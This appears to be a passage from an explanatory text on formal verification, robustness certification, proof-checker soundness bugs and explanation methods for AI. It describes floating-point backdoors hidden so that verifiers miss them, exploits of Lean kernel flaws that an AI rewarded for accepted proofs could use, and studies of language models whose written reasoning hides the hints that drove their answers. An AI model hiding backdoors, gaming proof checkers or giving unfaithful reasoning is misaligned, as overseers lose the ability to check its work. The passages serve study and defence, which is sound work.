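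Time limits matter more in the second row. The wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the normal one, but the verifier ran out of time on it more than twice as often. If every unfinished case were robust, the wide network would reach 74.6 per cent and the normal one 72.6, so the wide network could be the more robust of the two.

### Randomised smoothing

*Randomised smoothing* gives a robustness guarantee without examining the network's internals. The program makes many copies of an image, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel value, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer.

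Suppose the network f answers "cat" for a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is more than a half. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that the smoothed classifier then answers "cat" for every image within the distance

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of values falls. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of squared differences between their pixel values, which range from 0 to 1.

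The formula comes from a worst case. Changing the image by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. The share of "cat" answers falls fastest if a flat boundary at right angles to this movement separates them from the other answers. In that case the share is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which is above a half when d is less than R.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the program has to estimate it. Suppose σ is 0.25 and all 10,000 noisy copies produce "cat". By the 3/n rule, p is at least 0.9997 with 95 per cent confidence, and R is about 0.86. If only 9,000 copies produce "cat", the lower bound on p is about 0.895 and R falls to 0.31. Adding copies has diminishing returns, since even 100,000 unanimous answers raise R only from 0.86 to 1.0.

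The certificate is statistical, because the lower bound on p can be too high. Researchers often use 99.9 per cent confidence instead of 95 per cent to make this error rarer. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network, and using the smoothed classifier requires running the network many times for each image. But the method works for networks of any size or design.

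Its radius isn't directly comparable with the ε in the table above. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. A distance of 0.86 allows a change of just under 4/255 in all of them at once, or a change of 0.86 in only one, which is almost the full range from black to white.

### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are harder to bound than plain ReLU networks because they multiply together numbers that all depend on the input, and use softmax to turn scores into shares that add up to one. Winninger, Urban and Wei (2025) explain in *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation* that ordinary zonotopes can't represent the effect of softmax precisely. A more expressive version can, but existing ways of calculating its bounds take exponential time.

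Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, point out that standard bound propagation programs have to fit all their matrices on one graphics card. They adapt methods used to train large models to spread the work across several cards.

What can be proved depends on more than a network's size. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The two vision transformers in the competition had only about 70,000 parameters each and two or three layers, and their designers had replaced one of the usual components with a simpler one. For input changes of up to 1/255, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of their 200 robustness properties.

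Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200. This result is doubtful because ACT solved only a quarter of the problems in a group of ordinary image networks and made ten errors elsewhere. The designers had also removed images for which an attack could find a counterexample, so a false claim was unlikely to be detected.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies its method to the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. The method tries to prove that the model's most likely next token, a word or word fragment, stays the same when the numbers representing the text change slightly. Analyzing all 50,257 possible tokens exactly would take too much computation, so the method analyzes the leading candidates in detail and uses a looser bound for the rest. In one set of 50 tests, its result matched that of a search for counterexamples 25 times.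 In the other 25, the proof succeeded for the leading candidates but failed because of the looser bound. The search found no counterexamples to any of the proofs.

The largest current language models have thousands of times as many parameters, and their answers can be thousands of tokens long. Members of the NeuralSAT team published *ZonoGPT* in September 2026 as a step towards verifying large GPT models. A proof would still need a formal condition, and a rule such as "give no dangerous advice" isn't one.

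### What local robustness covers

A proof of local robustness covers one input and the inputs close to it. The 35.49 per cent in the table comes from thousands of separate proofs, and a new photograph would need another. Each proof shows only that the classifier's answer stays the same, so a classifier that labels every picture "cat" is perfectly robust even though many of its answers are wrong.

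A photograph shifted sideways by one pixel looks the same to a person, but the values along a sharp edge may change from black to white, far outside a limit of 8/255. The competition's MetaRoom problems deal with camera movements instead. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 MetaRoom properties, but some of the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

Language has no natural equivalent of a small change in brightness. Chen, Ladner and colleagues note in *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) that replacing words with synonyms can change a language model's prediction. To cover changes in wording, the designers of the competition's sentence problems generated variations of each sentence, used a language model to turn each variation into a list of 30 numbers, and found the smallest box containing those lists. The tools then checked whether a small classifier gave the same answer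 everywhere in the box.

Of the 1,080 properties, 418 were true and 662 were false. A counterexample in one of these boxes may not correspond to any sentence, so a false property doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier would misclassify a real sentence. A true property doesn't cover a rewording that nobody generated if the numbers representing it fall outside the box.

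## What a proof leaves out

A proof shows that a mathematical model satisfies a formal statement, but the real system can still fail even if the proof is correct. For example, the lane car may meet a gust stronger than Assumption A allows. The computer may calculate differently from the model, the program that checked the proof may have a fault, or the formal statement may not express the intended requirement.

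### When the computer rounds

Computers do most numerical work in *floating point*, which rounds each result to a fixed number of significant digits. Under Assumption A, the lane car never quite reaches an offset of 2 metres. But a program that simulates a full push at every step in double precision, a standard floating-point format, gets exactly 2 at step 54. The true value at that step is about 10⁻¹⁶ below 2. Double precision cannot represent that value, so the program rounds it up to 2.

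That error is harmless with a limit of 2.5 metres, but rounding can also change a result completely. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give an example with 2⁵³, which is about nine quadrillion. Double precision can't represent 2⁵³ + 1, so the result of a sum depends on the order of its terms:

2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0

2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1

Each neuron in a network adds up many numbers, in an order that can depend on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the computer processes at once. Suppose a verifier adds the three numbers in the second order and concludes that the sum is exactly 1. This is correct for the ideal network, where order makes no difference. But a deployed network that adds them in the first order outputs 0, which the verifier has ruled out. A verifier can therefore be sound for the ideal network but not for the deployed one.

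Szász and colleagues exploited this gap by hiding backdoors in a network that recognises handwritten digits. A few extra neurons calculate sums like the ones above, whose results depend on the order or precision of the computer's arithmetic, and make the network give wrong answers under chosen conditions. The network got 98.11 per cent of test images right with the backdoor inactive and 0.11 per cent with it active. In one case, accuracy on a graphics card rose from 0.11 to 98.11 per cent when the network processed ten images at a time instead of one.

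None of the verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested found every backdoor. These included β-CROWN, on which the competition winner α,β-CROWN builds. All of them missed a backdoor that responded to a change in precision. They also missed the one designed to be hardest to detect, although it didn't activate in any of the eight set-ups the researchers tried. If the computer always adds in the same known order, a verifier that follows this order and the same rounding rules can give a sound bound. Szász and colleagues don't offer a verifier that works without such assumptions.

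These networks were designed to be malicious. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) also examined ordinary ones. Its certifier uses a *Lipschitz constant* L, an upper bound on how fast the gap between the winning class's score and another class's score can change as the input changes. If the gap is larger than Lε for every other class, no input within distance ε can change the answer. The certifier has a formal proof of correctness and calculates with exact fractions, but the proof assumes that the network's arithmetic is also exact.

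Murray found false certificates for three ordinary image classifiers only at distances of about two millionths or less, and a search at the distances normally used for these networks found none. Murray then added a million to the output of every neuron in one network's last hidden layer and cancelled the effect in the next layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but in floating point the large numbers cause rounding errors. The altered network was still 98.33 per cent accurate, and the certifier certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. At least 24 of those certificates were false.

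Murray's replacement requires the gap to exceed Lε + δ, where δ bounds the effect of rounding for every input within distance ε. It rejects all the certificates that the counterexamples refuted, takes milliseconds per input, and lowers certified accuracy only slightly, except on CIFAR-10 images. It covers a simple type of network and assumes that the computer rounds every operation in the standard way. Murray checked the theory in the theorem prover Rocq, but the certifier that produced these results is a separate, unverified Python program.

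### Proved code on an unproved foundation

That Python program belongs to the *trusted base*, the software, hardware and assumptions that a proof relies on without proving them. A test of the compression library lean-zip shows why the contents of the trusted base matter. Lean is a language for writing both programs and proofs, and a program called the *kernel* checks the proofs. According to a June 2026 talk from Lean, a general-purpose AI converted the widely used library zlib into Lean and proved the code correct.

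In the version of lean-zip tested in April, the main theorem guaranteed that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. This theorem alone does not establish that the program compresses anything, because a program that returned its input unchanged would also satisfy it, although lean-zip has other theorems about the compression format. The main theorem also applies only to data that lean-zip itself has compressed, so it does not cover arbitrary files that an attacker could send.

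kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the library by *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. The tester removed the theorems and documentation, so that the AI model Claude wouldn't learn that the code had a proof and give up early. Claude then ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours. In 105,823,818 executions, they found no memory errors in the proved code.

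They did find two faults elsewhere. One was in Lean's *runtime*, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes of memory. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number the format allows, this sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserved 23 bytes and tried to read far more data into them. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the fault, which affected every version of Lean up to that time.

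The other fault was in lean-zip's archive parser, which reads the structure of a ZIP file. Nobody had proved anything about this parser. If a small file listed the size of its contents as several exabytes, the parser would try to reserve that much memory and crash.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested compilers on randomly generated programs. They found no errors in the proved optimising stages of the CompCert compiler, despite about six years of processor time, but found errors in the optimising stages of every other compiler they tested. CompCert's early faults were in parts without a proof.

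In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three verified systems, each running on several computers that cooperate over a network, and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the code that connects the proved part to its surroundings, three were in the specifications, two were in the verification tools, and none were in the proved protocols. Testing is therefore still useful after a proof, especially where proved code meets unproved code.

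Users also need to know which parts of a system have a proof. Symbolic Software (2026), in a dispute with the developers of a verified cryptographic library, reports that the library's build settings made the proof tool assume one module was correct without checking it. The project's status page still listed the module as verified. According to Symbolic Software, the module's specification had contained an error since August 2024, and a check would have shown that the code didn't match the specification.

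### Flaws in the proof checker

Lean's kernel is part of the trusted base too. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture states that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. Kumar's proof was invalid, but the official kernel accepted it, as did a recent version of nanoda, an independently written checker.

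Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, explains how this happened in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). A type in Lean can have a parameter that its contents never use. When the kernel processed certain nested definitions, it dropped such parameters without checking the expressions supplied for them. An invalid expression there could lead to a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Nanoda checked these expressions, but a different bug made it overlook a wrong type name when an expression extracted one part of a structure. Kumar's proof contained an expression that got past both programs.

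*Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, a security advisory by Brossard (2026), covers this same flaw and demonstrates a proof that 0 = 1. Rapid7's vulnerability record *CVE-2026-72844* also covers the flaw. Brossard wrote on 2 August that no stable version of Lean contained the fix, but Lean (2026) dates the stable release with the fix to 28 July.

Other reports from that summer describe different flaws. Lean's release notes for 22 July, 10 August and 21 August bring the total to eight flaws and a possible ninth.

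| Fixed | What went wrong | The fix | Which other checks caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | The kernel accepted some definitions containing variables that nothing had introduced | The kernel rejects them | Checking the finished proof in a separate process |
| 28 July | The kernel skipped expressions supplied for unused parameters (the Collatz flaw) | The kernel checks them | Nanoda, once its own bug was fixed |
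| 10 August | Three flaws in the handling of modules, type levels and internal names | Additional checks | Nanoda |
| 21 August | Whether two expressions counted as equal could depend on earlier comparisons | The kernel stores each comparison separately | Nanoda |
| 21 August | The kernel failed to reject an invalid expression and skipped a safeguard as a result | The kernel rejects it | Not nanoda; probably lean4lean, another checker |
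| 21 August | A counter in the runtime overflowed and corrupted memory | The counter stops at its limit | Checkers that don't use Lean's runtime |

AI helped people find or exploit all eight flaws. Each exploit needed deliberately constructed input, so the flaws cast little doubt on proofs by people who aren't trying to cheat. They matter more for proofs from an untrusted source, which may include an AI system rewarded for getting its proofs accepted.

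*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a wager on whether a false proof will survive both human and AI scrutiny within a year. One participant, who bets that one will, says that Kumar knowingly used the bug to promote a company and that anyone who reviewed the Collatz proof could see the cheating.

Lean can also accept a proof of a false statement even when its kernel has no flaw. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a function for extracting part of a text. For one extreme input, the function's logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Combining the two results "proves" that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Readers can detect the trick because Lean lists trust in the compiler among the proof's assumptions. Lean's developers corrected the function within five days.

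Using several checkers helps, but they can share flaws. The nanoda checker shared one with the official kernel, even though its developer wrote it separately and in another language. Butler and Finelli's objection to voting between separately written flight programs also applies here: programs written separately don't necessarily fail independently.

A stronger remedy is to prove the checker correct. In October, De Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean would include four additional checkers. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved it consistent under close human supervision. The proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche, but it relies on the consistency of set theory and on the official kernel, which checked it. A bug in the compiler or runtime could still make con-leche accept a false proof. A second version, con-ron, is therefore written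 in Rust, whose compiler and runtime are unlikely to have the same bug.

### Which statement the proof establishes

Even a perfect checker would confirm only the formal statement it receives. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows how easily that statement can be wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. If someone writes this in Lean for all natural numbers, the formal statement is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

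A Lean expert will notice this error in a two-line statement, but some statements rest on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated code define the terms in the theorem. Xena reports no known claim that anyone has carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. According to Xena, the best evidence for the definitions is that the proof succeeded, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

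Sometimes the formal statement isn't the advertised theorem. OpenAI published Lean code with 290 of its mathematical results in October 2026, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, so a reader who assumed it did would be responsible for the mistake.

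Even when the formal statement is right, the formal proof may not follow the written one. An AI system asked to produce a proof that Lean accepts can depart from the written argument wherever another approach works. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A formal proof that departs from the written one still establishes its own statement, but it doesn't show that every step in the accompanying paper is correct.

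### Whether anyone can model the world

Lean-zip's theorem concerns only data and code. A proof that an AI system won't harm anyone also needs a model of the people and things it affects. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a research programme built on such models. It has three components:

- The **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
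- The **specification** describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- The **verifier** produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

In the lane example, the equation and Assumption A are the world model, the 2.5-metre limit is the specification, and the argument that the car can't leave its invariant is the proof. For more complicated systems, the world model can include probabilities, and the guarantee can then be an upper limit on the chance of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't give enough confidence in very capable AI systems whose failure would be catastrophic. They also expect AI to help write the models and proofs.

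Andrew Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that nobody can build an adequate world model for the most serious threats. To prove that a newly designed DNA sequence is harmless, for example, a verifier would need a model of how it acts in a human body, and biologists have no model accurate enough. Predicting what people will do is at least as hard. Even with a perfect model, the verifier would still need precise measurements of the body or the people involved.

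One reply is that a model doesn't have to predict everything as long as it covers everything that could happen. Assumption A, for example, limits the pushes without predicting them. Similarly, a model of a pedestrian could allow any movement at up to 3 metres per second without describing the pedestrian's psychology.

But such a model can make useful behaviour impossible to prove safe. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 12 metres to stop. If a pedestrian is slightly closer than that, the car can't stop in time and needs almost 0.9 seconds to get past at full speed. The pedestrian can run 2.6 metres in that time. The car would therefore have to slow down for anyone standing within 2.6 metres of its path, which on many streets means nearly everyone on the pavement. Seshia, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal, warned of such spurious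 failures in 2017.

Another reply is to prove something narrower. The makers of a DNA synthesis machine could try to prove that it only produces sequences on an approved list, which requires a model of the machine instead of the human body. This would make misuse harder, but biologists would still have to decide which sequences belong on the list. The proof would also assume that nobody tampers with the machine.

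Supporters can also point out that every judgement about safety depends on assumptions about the world. A world model at least puts these assumptions in writing, so that critics can look for mistakes. This is a good reason to write the model down, but Dickson's objection to calling the result a guarantee still stands. The strength of the guarantee depends on how well people can test the model against reality. Such testing is feasible for a machine with known limits, but much harder for a society's response to a new technology.

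By late 2026, AI had made the verifier's part of the programme far more practical. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to over 13 million lines of Lean, and AI systems now write programs together with their proofs. The Signal Shot project aims to verify the protocol and code of the messaging service Signal. Lean's developers run it with Signal and the Beneficial AI Foundation of Max Tegmark, another co-author of the 2024 proposal.

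These projects concern mathematics and software, for which people can write precise definitions. They don't provide the models of people and biology that Dickson considers out of reach. A proof about Signal's code could rule out many technical attacks, but it wouldn't protect a user who hands an unlocked phone to a thief.

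## Explaining why a system fails

A counterexample shows that a system fails, but an engineer who wants to repair it also needs to know why. A failure can have several correct explanations, even for the lane car. Under Assumption B, three pushes of 1.5 metres take the car to 2.625 metres, just over its limit.

| Push | Contribution to the final offset | Share | Final offset without this push | Largest value that would have prevented the failure |
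|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.375 | 14% | 2.25 | 1 |
| Second | 0.75 | 29% | 1.875 | 1.25 |
| Last | 1.5 | 57% | 1.125 | 1.375 |

*Attribution* divides an outcome among its causes. It assigns 57 per cent of the outcome to the last push, because the steering rule has had no time to correct that push. But all three pushes were necessary, since removing any one of them keeps the car within its limit. A *counterfactual* describes a change that would have led to a different outcome. Here, the car would have stayed within its limit if the last push had been 1.375 metres or less.

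These answers don't conflict, because they address different questions. The first is how much each push added, the second is whether the failure would have happened without it, and the third is how much smaller it would have had to be to prevent the failure. Using one answer for another question can mislead. For example, an engineer who hears only that the first push contributed 14 per cent might wrongly conclude that the car would have failed without it.

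The robustness score identifies the moment when the margin was smallest, step 3 here, but not the pushes that led to it. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues describe finding the responsible inputs as harder than finding that moment.

### Shrinking a counterexample

A failing run often contains many parts that are irrelevant to the failure. *Delta debugging*, a method by Andreas Zeller and Ralf Hildebrandt, removes parts of the run and checks whether it still fails. If it does, the method continues with the shorter run. If removing any large part makes the failure disappear, the method tries smaller parts.

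Suppose a search finds a failure with the pushes 0.2, −0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.6, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5, which take the car to 2.71 metres. With the first four set to zero, the car still reaches 2.70 metres, so the program discards them. Neither half of the remaining four causes a failure alone, so the program tries removing single pushes. Without the push of 0.6, the car still reaches 2.625 metres, so the program discards that push too. Removing any one of the last three prevents the failure, so the program stops.

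The result is *1-minimal*, meaning that removing any single element makes the failure disappear, but a shorter result may exist. If a long run contains one failure from four pushes of 1.4 metres and another from three pushes of 1.5 metres, the program may return the four pushes. It can't drop any of them, because even without the earliest, the car reaches only 2.45 metres.

All this assumes that one run is enough to show whether the failure is still there. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) adapts the method to systems that behave differently each time. Its test systems are a lift-dispatching program that makes random choices, a small rover in a simulator with irregular timing, and a robot arm whose controller turns random noise into movements. The adapted method first groups the original failures by type and normally selects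 the most common type. It then runs each shortened test 30 times and accepts it if this type of failure has not become much rarer and its measured characteristics do not differ significantly from before. For example, if the original test failed this way in 15 of 30 runs, the shortened one has to do so in at least 12.

Thirty runs per candidate are slow, so a faster version screens candidates with single runs and goes back to an earlier candidate if a later, fuller check fails. Another version starts the shortened run from a calm moment, such as when all the lifts are standing still. On average, it cut the simulated time before the failure by 83 to 96 per cent for the lifts, where a test covered a whole day and thousands of passengers, and by 60 to 84 per cent for the rover.

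The shortened runs also tended to reproduce the failure more reliably than the originals. Valle and colleagues attribute this to removing earlier events that added random variation. Using fewer runs per check could undo this benefit. On one of the rover's circuits, shortened runs reproduced the failure 56 per cent of the time with 10 runs per check and 100 per cent of the time with 30.

A shortened counterexample is misleading if it fails for a different reason from the original. The statistical check can miss this, because finding no significant difference between two sets of failures doesn't show that they are the same, especially when there are few failures. Valle and colleagues acknowledge this limit and don't claim that their results are 1-minimal.

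### Describing a whole class of failures

A single counterexample, even a short one, doesn't show what it has in common with other failures. Anthony Corso's thesis *Algorithms for black-box safety validation* (2021) presents a method that describes failures with a signal temporal logic formula about the disturbances. The method finds the formula by *genetic programming*, which repeatedly combines and alters the most successful candidates. A candidate scores higher if disturbances that satisfy it make the system fail.

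For three-step runs of the lane car under Assumption B, one possible description is

G[0,2] (w ≥ 1.43)

A run always fails when all three pushes are at least 1.43 metres. But if the pushes are uniformly distributed, this description covers only 13 per cent of the failing sequences. Another description requires the pushes to exceed 1, 1.25 and 1.375 metres respectively, the values in the last column of the table. It covers every failing sequence, but only one in six of the sequences that satisfy it fails.

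A description therefore needs two tests. The engineer first draws new disturbances that satisfy the formula and counts how many cause a failure, then checks whether failures found by other searches also satisfy it. The exact condition for this system, 0.25 w(0) + 0.5 w(1) + w(2) > 2.5, passes both tests but is harder to understand quickly, and for most systems nobody knows the exact condition.

### Shapley values

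In the table, each push's contribution is easy to calculate because the pushes simply add up. When causes interact, a common solution is the *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory. Let v(S) be the outcome when only the causes in the set S are present. With n causes in total, cause i receives

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S of the other causes, and |S| is the number of causes in S. In other words, the causes arrive one at a time in a random order, and φᵢ is the average change when cause i arrives.

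If the outcome is the lane car's final offset, the three pushes receive 0.375, 0.75 and 1.5, as before. If the outcome is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, each push receives a third, because the failure occurs only when all three are present. The same method can assign the last push 57 or 33 per cent of the responsibility, depending on how the engineer defines the outcome.

The result also depends on the *baseline*, the value that replaces an absent cause. So far this has been a push of zero, but suppose the engineer instead uses 1.2 metres, a typical push on a windy day. Replacing the first push with 1.2 metres leaves the car at 2.55 metres, which is still a failure, so the failure now depends only on the other two pushes. They receive a half each and the first push receives zero, even though reducing the first push to 1 metre would have prevented the failure.

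The Shapley values always add up to the difference between the actual outcome and the baseline outcome. This is useful for checking the arithmetic, but not for checking whether the engineer chose a suitable outcome or baseline. The number of sets of causes doubles with each additional cause, so SHAP, a popular tool for explaining machine-learning models, usually estimates the values from a sample of sets.

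### Surrogate models and counterfactuals

A *surrogate* is a simple model that imitates a complicated one. The LIME method, for example, generates many variations of one input, runs the original model on them and fits a linear model to the results. The linear model's coefficients serve as the explanation. For the lane car's final offset after three steps, a linear surrogate recovers the weights 0.25, 0.5 and 1 exactly.

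A surrogate can be badly wrong outside the region where it was fitted. Suppose a fault makes the steering stop correcting whenever the car is more than 2 metres off centre. A surrogate fitted to runs where the car stayed within 2 metres of centre would still have the weights 0.25, 0.5 and 1. For pushes of 1.5, 1.5 and 0.5 metres, it predicts an offset of 1.625 metres, but the faulty car reaches 2.75. Comparing the surrogate with the original system on new inputs, including inputs like those in the failure, can reveal such errors.

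To find a counterfactual, a program searches for the smallest change that alters the outcome. Someone has to decide which changes count as small and which are possible. A weaker gust would have prevented the lane car's failure, but the engineer can change only the steering. If the steering rule corrected 55 per cent of the offset at each step instead of 50, the same three pushes would move the car to an offset of only 2.48 metres.

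Rerunning the failure with this change confirms the counterfactual. The change would still be a poor repair, because a fourth push of 1.5 metres takes the car to 2.62 metres. Under Assumption B, the rule has to correct at least 60 per cent to keep the car within its limit in runs of any length. A change that prevents one counterexample has to be checked again, by the search or the proof, before anyone relies on it.

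### Saliency maps that hardly depend on the model

For image classifiers, explanations often take the form of a *saliency map*, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a map's convincing appearance, such as highlighting the bird in a photograph, is poor evidence that it explains the classifier. An edge detector produces similar-looking maps without using any information about the classifier.

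"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" proposes two tests. The first replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the input. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change. The second trains a new network on images with shuffled labels. The network can memorise these labels, but they are unrelated to what the images show, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

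The simplest method, which measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the output, passed. So did GradCAM, which works with larger regions of the image. Guided backpropagation failed. It calculates the same gradients as the simplest method but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, and its maps stayed almost the same even when all the weights were random. Other methods gave mixed results. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of the bird remained visible after several layers had become random, so a person looking at the map could easily miss that the signs of the values, which distinguish evidence for the answer from evidence against it, had become unrelated to the original ones.

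*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) criticises the randomisation tests, showing that their results depend on the images and the task. It uses images that contain several objects, only one of which determines the label, so it is clear which object a good map should highlight. Guided backpropagation passed this modified check. With ordinary photographs, nobody knows what the correct map is. Passing a randomisation test shows only that a method's maps depend on the network, not that they are accurate.

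### When attribution is no better than guessing

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if an input changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, cite a study of cancer trials that took a Shapley value near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results. They proved that such conclusions are unreliable for any attribution method with two properties:

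- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over the baseline.
- **Linearity:** if the model just adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's attribution depends only on its own function.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, and they can give identical attributions for two models that respond in opposite ways to a small change in the input. For example, two models might each have a single input x, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. The first model's output is x. The second model's output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 0.5, then falls steadily and passes 1 at x = 1. Both outputs go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input, so by completeness both attributions are 1. But increasing x slightly above 1 raises the first output and lowers the second.

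The theorem requires the input to vary continuously around its actual value and the baseline to include values outside the neighbourhood in question. The class of possible models must also include ones that behave in any given way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. Under these conditions, any rule that uses the attribution to decide between two kinds of behaviour near the input has a sensitivity and specificity that add up to at most 1, which is no better than a coin toss.

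Sensitivity and specificity here refer to the worst possible model, so explanation methods might do better on models trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with networks trained on five tables of data and three sets of images. They used each method to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output depended noticeably on an input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method was clearly better than guessing on images.

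The theorem does not apply to models known to be linear, and plain gradients remain reliable for sufficiently small changes. The theorem also does not show that SHAP miscalculates anything, because SHAP compares an output with a baseline rather than predicting the effect of a small change. To find that effect, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model again, which is reliable but can take many runs. In their example with ten inputs, detecting a dependence more than 90 per cent of the time takes about 20,000 runs.

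Even a ranking of inputs by importance can be impossible to get right. Suppose a lender trains a model on income and spending, which rise and fall together. One training run may produce a model that relies mainly on income, and another an equally accurate model that relies mainly on spending. No single ranking is correct for both models, so a ranking method must change its result between them, be wrong for at least one, or leave the two inputs unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a general proof of this, checked in Lean.

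### What a language model's stated reasons show

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This *chain of thought* may explain the answer, but it is *faithful* only if it includes the factors that influenced the answer. Researchers can test this by introducing a factor that influences the answer and checking whether the chain of thought mentions it.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 models with downloadable weights 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. Models switched to the suggested answer after a text hint in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, used as a grader, judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint's role in 69.7 per cent of these cases, from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters in use explained little of the difference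 between models. Each comparison used only one run with the hint and one without, so some switches may have had other causes.

The result also depends on the grader. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied other graders to the same cases. One searched the reasoning for key phrases and, if it found none, passed the reasoning to three language models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrases and three models |
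|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor supposedly believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's data contains an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All cases | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two graders measured different things. A model might write that a professor favours answer C, then give unrelated arguments for C. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement, whereas Claude had to decide whether the reasoning relied on the professor's opinion. The choice of grader also changed the ranking of the 12 models, with Qwen3.5-27B the most faithful by the phrase search but seventh by Claude's verdicts.

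Users who see only the final answer learn much less. A rougher keyword search found some mention of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. Young suggests that the models suppress mention of the hint in their answers, but a simpler explanation may be that short answers leave out most of the reasoning.

Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also finds unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with a different argument each time. If it answers "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked whether it is shorter, at least one of the arguments is probably not the real reason for the answer. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but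 not entirely so.

Monitors also read written reasoning to catch misbehaviour. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report for the UK AI Security Institute that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor advanced AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

### Changing the supposed cause

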